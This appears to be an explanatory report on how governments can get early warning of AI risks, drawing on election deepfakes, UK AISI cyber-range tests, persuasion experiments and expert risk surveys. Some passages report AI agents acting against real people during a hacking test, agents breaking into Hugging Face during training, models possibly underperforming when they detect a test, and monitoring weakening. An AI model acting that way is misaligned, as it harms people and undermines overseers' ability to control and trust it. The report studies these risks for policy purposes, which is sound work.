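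The two newest threats had the shortest delays between a public event and an official response, but four cases are too few to show that governments are getting faster. The table also can't include recent threats to which nobody has responded, because their delays haven't ended yet.

The bigger problem is that the table includes only threats that materialized. It can show how long a response took, but not how often a warning deserves one. A fairer study would pick 100 warnings at random from documents published in 2018, then check what had happened with each threat by 2026. If only five of the threats had caused serious harm, a policy of acting on every warning would look much less attractive than it does from these four cases.

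### AI disinformation in the 2024 elections

At least one well-known warning proved exaggerated. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, citing AI and that year's many elections. Later that month, thousands of New Hampshire voters got phone calls in which a fake voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary.

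The Federal Communications Commission responded 18 days later by ruling that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent. It didn't need a new law because a 1991 law already covered artificial voices. The first response to sexual deepfakes took much longer, even though they were already harming people on a large scale.

Deepfakes were less common than feared. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they changed the results. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, then both at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half weren't meant to deceive. They argued that people could have made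 most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

Some of the warnings may have prevented the harm they predicted. OpenAI said ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the US candidates in the month before the election. But people could have used other image generators, so one company's refusals probably don't explain why so little AI-generated content went viral across several countries. These studies also mostly counted content that someone had identified as AI-generated, so they would have missed convincing fakes and private conversations with chatbots.

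The prediction was wrong about the size of the harm in 2024, but that doesn't tell us what will happen in later elections with much better AI. The prediction would have been easier to judge and more useful to election officials if the people making it had said how many voters they expected deepfakes to reach and by when.

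## Controlled experiments and tests of AI models

Researchers can often find out whether an AI model can do something dangerous before anyone uses it to cause harm. They need only the model and a safe copy of the situation people are worried about, so they don't have to wait for an event, as they do with incident records and case histories. Tests are therefore one of the earliest signals a government can get, although they show much more about what a model can do than about how much harm will follow.

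### How a test works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested how well AI models can hack since 2023. It began with questions in a chat, moved on to puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag", and now also simulates attacks on whole company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one of these simulations, The Last Ones, which follows the usual steps:

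1. The testers choose a dangerous task. Here it is taking over a small, weakly defended company network, which involves 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.
2. They build a simulation, so that no real company gets hurt.
3. They give the model access to the network and tell it to attack.
4. They count how many steps the model completes and check whether it finishes.
5. They repeat the attempt, typically 10 times, and run the same test on each new leading model.

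Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Counting steps can reveal progress before any model succeeds. An official who tracked only whether a model had taken over the network would have seen no progress until April, even though Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. Models also improved quickly on the puzzles. No model could solve the expert-level ones before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

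### The hardest network

Once models can beat a weakly defended network, it is no longer a good test of which models are strongest. AISI therefore built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took five months. A security firm helped build Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Testers had planted a weakness in earlier networks for models to find, but they did not plant one in Zero Energy.

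On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had obtained the administrator's password hash for the research department in every completed run. The hash is a scrambled form of the password that gives an attacker control of the department's Windows systems. The models started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no user account there, and their only instruction was to get the hash.

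| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

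Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them from AISI's technical report:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- A Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
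- A setup error gave the models extra starting access. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. A typical run lasted 15 hours or more, which would give a good security team time to notice, but a small firm may have nobody watching its network overnight.

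With the safeguards switched off, the test is a poor guide to what an ordinary ChatGPT user could do. It is a better guide to what a determined attacker might manage, because sophisticated attackers can often get past safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report*'s second update found.

Other conditions may have made the attack harder. The simulated company had no employees for the models to trick and none of the neglected old systems that build up in real networks. AISI also says a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which a police force might most want to know.

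### What eight months means for a yearly review

About eight months passed between the first success on the weakly defended network and the announcement about the hardest one. Suppose a government reviews AI risks every March. In 2026, it would have correctly reported that no model had taken over even a weakly defended test network. By its 2027 review, models would have beaten both networks, and the government would have missed the chance to warn companies in the months in between.

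The eight months don't measure how fast a single ability improved, because the two networks are different. Zero Energy didn't exist in April, so nobody knows how Mythos Preview would have done on it. OpenAI's models all faced the same network, so comparing them is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, which shows that an ability can go from absent to reliable between one model and a later one.

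AISI has also revised its estimate of how fast models' hacking ability is growing. It tracks this by the length of the hacking tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first estimate implies tasks almost three times as long and the second almost six times, so a plan based on the November estimate would have been badly out of date by February.

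Defenders must also consider open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company controlling access. These models trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. But if the gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's November test results between March and June 2027. A review that first mentioned those results in March 2027 would give companies at most three months to prepare.

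The NCSC has already told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. For fast-moving AI abilities such as hacking, a government would do better to update its assessment whenever a major model comes out, and keep the yearly review for risks that change more slowly.

### Two experiments on AI persuasion

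Some feared harms depend on how people react to AI, so researchers have to run experiments on people as well as models. Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting evidence on whether AI could manipulate public opinion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people who were given a chatbot for everyday use, which covertly tried to persuade some of them.

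| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Velez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 6,923 people recruited online, in 18,978 conversations | 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota |
| Design | Random assignment to a text chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI discussing a neutral topic | Random assignment to eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot, an ordinary one, or an ordinary one followed by one openly persuasive chat |
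| Subject | 10 British policy questions, and donations to a charity | Universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone |
| Main result | AI moved opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and elite debaters by about 8 | Covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point, and the open chat by 21 |

The human persuaders in the first experiment were 56 debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policy questions, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI was still more persuasive. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI also raised more than three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers did.

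AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

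In the second experiment, participants first used the chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, it argued against their existing view on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention.

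The 1-point shift isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, because the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7. A more sensitive measure combining three questions did detect a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The rarity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had shifted their views as much as people in the open chat did, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, roughly five times what the experiment found. A passing mention of basic income in a chat about something else is probably much weaker than a full argument.

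The two results are compatible, because the first experiment measured the effect of a persuasive conversation, while the second also measured how often one happens. Together, they should make officials less worried about a popular chatbot covertly persuading its users and more worried about situations where someone can start the conversation, such as a political campaign that texts voters. Covert persuasion also has a commercial drawback, since participants in that group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

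Velez and colleagues point out that even a small effect from covert persuasion could still matter in a close election, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions. But they chose a subject on which people's views should be easy to change and paid participants to have at least 10 conversations a week, so ordinary use might produce an even smaller effect.

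When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from about 13 points to 2. An election regulator with limited staff should therefore probably watch the last few weeks of a campaign most closely.

### Why a test result can mislead

A successful test shows that something is possible, but not how often it will happen. A government can't infer from GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes how many criminals will try the same attack, how many will get past the safeguards, or how many companies are as exposed as the simulated one. Similarly, someone who knew only about the 21-point effect of the open chat in the persuasion studies could have greatly overestimated what a covert campaign would achieve.

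A model's failure on a test can also mislead. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. A newer version of the model later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A failure is best read as a result for one version of a model, with one budget, on one date.

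Small numbers of runs add more uncertainty. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a model that succeeds in 12 of 12 attempts could have a true rate of about 80%. This uncertainty hardly matters for a defender, since a criminal who fails once can try again for another $168, but it matters when someone claims that one model is slightly more dangerous than another.

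Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A model that does might behave more safely than in real use, or perform below its true ability, making the result too reassuring. This is a bigger problem for tests that look for bad behaviour than for tests of ability in which the model succeeds. If a model recovers the administrator's password hash, it can do so whether or not it recognised the test.

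Tests can themselves cause harm. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most testing around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. Governments that want early signals have to pay for such security too, and accept that an accident may leave them without new results for weeks.

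### Who runs the tests, and whether the results are comparable

AI companies test their own models, and some also let government institutes and private firms test them. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to Britain's AISI, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But many governments still can't do much testing of their own. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were relatively well prepared in setting up institutions but weaker in technical evaluation.

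Even AISI depends on companies' goodwill, because it has no legal power to demand access to a model. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing press reports, say AISI regained access after 17 days. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in just four days, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model later that month. A 17-day gap at the wrong time could have prevented any testing before release.

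Results from different testers are hard to compare. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and found a sharp increase in its abilities. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while AISI reported that the same model had beaten a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The two findings may not conflict, because the testers used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. AISI's setup error and the disabled Windows feature could also explain part of the difference.

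The wording matters because companies use it in their safety rules. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models, but an official who had read only Irregular's conclusion might doubt it. A threshold meant to require action needs a definition that two testers would apply the same way.

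Several national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free testing tool. Sharing a tool makes results a little easier to compare, but two teams can still use it to run very different tests. It would help more if every tester published the same basic facts with each result, such as the number of attempts, the budget, the state of the safeguards, the defences and the starting access. Officials could then at least see why two results differ.

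### Whether monitoring is keeping up

Even a good test before release can't cover everything an agent might do afterwards, so companies also use monitors. These are often other AI models, which check an agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning, and can block an action before it causes harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported on how easy it is to catch agents doing something undesirable. AISI had predicted in May that oversight would become harder without effective intervention. Its later tests suggest that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

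In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risks and overseeing the most advanced systems. It added that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's training and testing.

If so, testing a finished model shortly before release will come too late for some risks. To detect these risks earlier, a government would need access to models still in development, or at least to records of companies' internal tests. AISI plans to develop better practices with the companies and says it isn't trying to impose requirements on them, so for now this access also depends on what the companies agree to share.

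## Expert surveys and forecasts that rank the risks

A government deciding which risk to deal with first needs some idea of what is likely to happen over the next few years. Experiments and incident records can't provide that for most AI risks, so researchers ask experts for estimates.

The most detailed recent attempt to rank AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study that surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

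That figure is easy to misread because it depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe and on who answered. The ranking is more useful, mainly because three of the risks come near the top no matter how they are measured.

### How the study worked

The research team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, took its 24 risks from MIT's risk repository and ran three rounds:

1. In September 2025, experts estimated how much harm each risk would cause over the next five years. They could also explain their answers.
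2. In October, they saw charts of everyone's answers along with anonymous comments, and could change their own answers.
3. In November, they did the same again with October's results.

Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The table shows three of the scale's ten types of harm, and MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* has the full scale.

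| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No more than minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
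| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

For each of two scenarios, experts scored every risk by the worst type of harm it could cause. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on without new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### The five highest-ranked risks

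Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity on the scale from 1 to 5. These five ranked highest under business as usual. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
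| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what an AI system can do, such as deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or countries release unsafe systems to stay ahead.

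With mitigations, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralization (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. The researchers left one of the 24, AI welfare (possible harm to AI systems themselves), out of their charts because the scale didn't cover such harm and experts interpreted the question differently.

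The order within the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. A panel could close that gap by moving 5 of its 100 points up one level. Different groups of experts also rated different risks, so a slightly more pessimistic group could raise the ranking of the risks it rated.

### How the choice of measure changes the order

To calculate mean severity, multiply each level by its probability and add up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts rate two risks like this:

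| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered viruses | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Fraud | 2% | 8% | 40% | 43% | 7% |

The sum is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.90 + 1.20 + 1.00 = 3.45 for engineered viruses and 0.02 + 0.16 + 1.20 + 1.72 + 0.35 = 3.45 for fraud. The two risks have the same mean severity, although a catastrophe is almost three times as likely from the viruses.

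MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* plots another measure, the chance of at least substantial harm. Fraud scores higher on that measure, at 90% compared with 80% for the other risk. A minister could therefore rank either risk first, or rank them equally, without contradicting any of the experts.

The difference doesn't show up in mean severity because every step on the scale counts equally, even though most steps are a hundredfold increase in money. If a severe outcome cost $1 billion and a catastrophic one $1 trillion, the expected loss would be about $200 billion for the viruses and $70 billion for fraud. Despite its name, mean severity already includes how likely each level is, so it doesn't measure severity alone.

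The real results change in the same way. False information ranks fifth by mean severity but at best seventh by chance of catastrophe, behind governance failure (about 14%) and AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones (about 17%). The experts apparently expect false information to cause serious harm quite reliably, but to cause catastrophe less often.

The project's paper ranks risks by mean severity, while MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* sorts them by chance of catastrophe by default. The website wrongly describes the chance of catastrophe as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average number of points that experts put on that level, so every expert could have thought a catastrophe was unlikely but possible.

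There is a third order as well. The researchers asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that most concerned them, from the full list of 24. The most common choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralization (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence (22.1%)
- loss of a shared reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

Overreliance on AI came 8th on this list but 20th by severity, partly because everyone could pick it as a concern, but only those who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a risk outside someone's own field may seem more striking, or that experts worry about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

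The scale seems poorly suited to overreliance, because none of its ten types of harm covers loneliness, emotional dependence or a student's loss of skills. If a teenager gives up his friends for a chatbot, that counts for little on the scale unless he is physically hurt. A health ministry that used only the severity ranking could decide to ignore chatbot dependence, even though the same panel put it in the top third of its concerns.

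Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization are in the top five on all of these measures, including the chance of catastrophe with mitigations. This is the most consistent part of the ranking, so a government could reasonably start with these three risks without first settling which measure is best.

### Who is vulnerable and who should act

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk, and how responsible each group is for dealing with it, from 1 to 5. The median ratings across most of the risks were:

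| Group | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI users, and other people whom AI affects | 4 to 5 | At most moderate |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | – | 4 to 5 |
| Providers of computing power, cloud services and data | 2 | Comparatively low |

Of 14 industries, the experts considered information, national security and finance the most vulnerable. Co-author Peter Slattery says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that each faces different risks. Finance, for instance, is exposed to fraud and market manipulation, while publishers and broadcasters are more exposed to misinformation. The experts also rated health care highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

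The people most at risk therefore have little power to reduce that risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that this is normal in other industries. Airline passengers don't inspect engines, but regulators, binding standards and courts protect them. For AI, such protections are new or missing, and a company that slows down to make its product safer may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Not everyone on the panel agreed. One expert compared developers to knife makers and argued that a manufacturer who had to answer for every stabbing would sell only blunt knives. Another thought cloud companies deserved more of the blame, because they choose which models to offer and how much to charge for safety checks. These disputes are partly about fairness, so more data wouldn't settle them.

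The ratings are also hard to turn into law. "Responsibility" combines who ought to act, who is able to act, and who causes the harm. A regulator could score 5 because it has a duty to protect the public, even if it has neither the staff nor the legal power to do so. The panel also had few members from the two groups it held most responsible. Of those who named their type of employer, 12 worked in government and 9 at leading AI companies, or 9% together.

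The experts agreed most about who was extremely vulnerable. They reached consensus on 81% of those ratings, but on only 14% of the "moderate" ones. The consensus rule probably explains some of this difference. It required 90% of answers to be within a point of the median and more than 60% to match it. An "extremely vulnerable" rating meant a median of 5, which is possible only if at least half the experts chose 5, so these ratings were always close to the 60% threshold or above it.

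### What counts as a catastrophe

The study counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also a loss of $100 billion in which nobody dies, or a total surveillance state. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) therefore misstated the experts' estimate when it reported a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm "that could kill millions".

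These outcomes are far from equal. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each life at $100,000. American regulators typically use a figure above $10 million, which would make $100 billion equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. The averages don't show how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities refers to mass death and how much to economic loss.

The financial threshold may also be easier to reach than it seems. The researchers raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial run, because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. They asked about harm "over the next 5 years" but didn't make clear whether losses could be added together across those years. At least some respondents assumed they could, since comments on both discrimination and false information refer to a threshold of $20 billion a year, a fifth of the total.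 Anyone who read the question that way could predict a "catastrophe" from steady losses to scams, without any single disaster.

The scale also has a gap. A loss of $50 billion falls between "severe" and "catastrophic," so experts had to round it up or down. Rounding up would raise the estimated chance of catastrophe most for risks whose harm is mainly financial.

Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference point rather than an objective threshold, and accept that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. But they write that many official frameworks would treat such a risk as "intolerable", citing guidelines for dams. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), co-author Neil Thompson makes a similar comparison with nuclear power and aviation. The comparison is fair for the part of the 10% that involves mass deaths, but weak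 for the part that involves only money lost over five years. Separate figures for deaths, money and political harm would let readers check the comparison.

### Why the 18 figures can't be combined

If the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance each were independent, and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15%. The individual chances can't simply be added, because they would total 180%.

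But the risks aren't independent, and some overlap. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could count as a catastrophe under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the model's developer had released it early to beat a rival, the same attack could count a third time under competitive dynamics, which Slattery describes as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

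Taken at face value, the panel's figures imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk, and 100%, depending on how much the risks overlap. Nobody asked the experts for a combined figure, and MIT Sloan warns in its press release against calculating one.

Adding the separate probabilities gives the expected number of categories with a catastrophe, even when the categories overlap. Eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more add up to at least 2.1. If no category has had a catastrophe by September 2030, that will be some evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, but not proof, because overlapping risks tend to happen together or not at all.

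### Who answered

People who worry about AI risks are probably overrepresented on the panel. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Most of the other 109 participants seem to have volunteered through a public form or come through professional networks. Someone who thinks AI risks are exaggerated has less reason to spend three rounds rating them. Experts also rated only their own areas, and people often choose to study a danger because it worries them.

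Of the panellists who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. The panel may therefore know little about how AI affects farm workers in Kenya or call centres in Colombia. It is hard to tell which way this skews the numbers, but Kenya's government, for example, should be careful about adopting the ranking.

The averages also hide sharp disagreement about catastrophe, especially for risks with no track record. For example, six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety combined these into 9.7%, using a method that reduces the influence of the highest answers. A simple average, which Saeri and colleagues used for their experts' answers, would be 17%, so the choice of method can cut the estimate by nearly half.

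The biggest gap for policymakers is that nobody asked the experts which risks are easiest to reduce, or at what cost. The mitigation scenario gives some indication, because the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, while the chance from power centralization fell from 18% to 11%. But the term "pragmatic mitigations" was not defined further. One expert might have imagined voluntary safety tests and another a binding treaty, so the figures don't show what a government would have to do to achieve these reductions.

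### Forecasters' much lower estimates

Another way to get probabilities is to ask people who have predicted well in the past. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together AI specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Participants estimated how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period. For 2030, the median estimate was 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI specialists.

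The Delphi panel's highest figure is about 60 times the specialists' estimate and over 2,000 times the superforecasters'. Much of the difference must come from the definitions, since the tournament required 800 times as many deaths and didn't count financial loss. But who answers also matters, since the specialists' estimate was 35 times the superforecasters' on an identical question. The gap was smaller for 2100, with specialists at 12% and superforecasters at about 2%.

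Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament's numbers are lower, but describe their own results as "broadly consistent" with estimates from forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. Their evidence is a single question, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. The table compares the three definitions.

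| | Delphi study | Metaculus question | 2022 tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed | More than 1 million | At least 1,000 | About 800 million |
| Financial loss that counts instead | $100 billion | $200 billion | None |
| Deadline | September 2030 | End of 2031 | 2030 |
| Answer | 21.5% for the highest single risk | 25% in late 2024, 40% in October 2025 | 0.01% to 0.35% |

The Metaculus figures are close to the study's, but the questions are so different that the similarity means little. An accident that killed 1,000 people would count on Metaculus, while the Delphi study would class it only as severe. A post on the forum LessWrong, *probability of ai caused disaster*, explains that Metaculus also requires a malfunction, so it wouldn't count a criminal ordering an AI to attack a power grid. This requirement excludes most of what the study calls weapons and cyberattacks. Only 37 people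 had answered the Metaculus question by late 2024.

Forecasts depend heavily on how much harm an event must cause to count. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance of an AI malfunction that caused at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, twice the chance they gave for one that caused at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage.

The claim of rough agreement holds only in a weak sense. Any estimate from about 2% to 100% is "within a factor of ten" of 21.5%, and the one question cited measures something else. The study's numbers may be right, but forecasting platforms haven't confirmed them. Asking a group of forecasters the Delphi question, word for word, would test whether they agree.

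### The forecasters' record on AI

Superforecasters have a good record overall but a poor one on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

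Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

This is a good reason to think 0.01% is too low, because someone who expected slow progress would also have expected AI in 2030 to be fairly weak and so less able to do damage. But the record doesn't show how much higher the number should be. Todd scored forecasts of abilities and revenue, not of disasters, and AI can improve faster than expected without causing a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the short-term forecasts in 2025 and found that their accuracy was unrelated to how worried the forecasters were about extinction.

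Neither group has a track record on the question governments care about most. The specialists know the technology better but may be too alarmed, while the superforecasters are practised forecasters but misjudged how fast AI would advance. An official who has to quote a number for AI catastrophe by 2030 should give both estimates with their definitions. Because those definitions differ, an average of the two would not describe any particular event.

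### AI compared with other global risks

The Delphi study compares AI risks only with one another, so a finance ministry can't use it to choose between AI safety and flood defences. The World Economic Forum's yearly survey covers AI along with war, climate and the economy. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, over 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society rated the severity of 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten.

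"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over a two-year horizon but 5th over ten years, the biggest climb of any risk. The respondents apparently regard general harm from AI as serious but not imminent. Misinformation and disinformation ranked 2nd over two years and 4th over ten.

This ranking seems to conflict with the Delphi panel, which saw a substantial chance of catastrophe within five years, but the Forum's survey divides the harm from AI among several categories. A respondent might reasonably count criminals using AI to shut down a hospital as cyber insecurity, and a fake video of a president as disinformation. The AI category, ranked 30th, covers only the remaining harms. Most of the respondents are also not AI specialists, and they rated severity without giving probabilities.

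The news also affects the two-year list, which may be why misinformation ranked first before the 2024 elections. A rank can't be right or wrong the way a probability can, because "second most severe" doesn't specify what will happen or by when. The Forum's survey shows reasonably well what leaders are worried about, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much harm to expect.

### Panels that ask more than once

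The Delphi experts finished the survey in November 2025, before any AI model had taken over a test network and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some of them would probably answer differently now. Saeri and colleagues recommend repeating it as AI changes.

The Forecasting Research Institute has begun something like this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys more than 300 experts every month over three years and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, a change in the results is more likely to mean that experts changed their minds than that different people responded. Many of the questions can be settled within a year or two, so a government can check which experts have been right before relying on their longer forecasts. However, the panel mostly asks about AI's progress and its effects on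 the economy, and doesn't rank a full list of risks.

AI systems could make frequent forecasts much cheaper. In mid-2025 a team of the best forecasting bots trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A ministry could have a bot re-estimate 24 risks every week for less than it costs to convene experts once.

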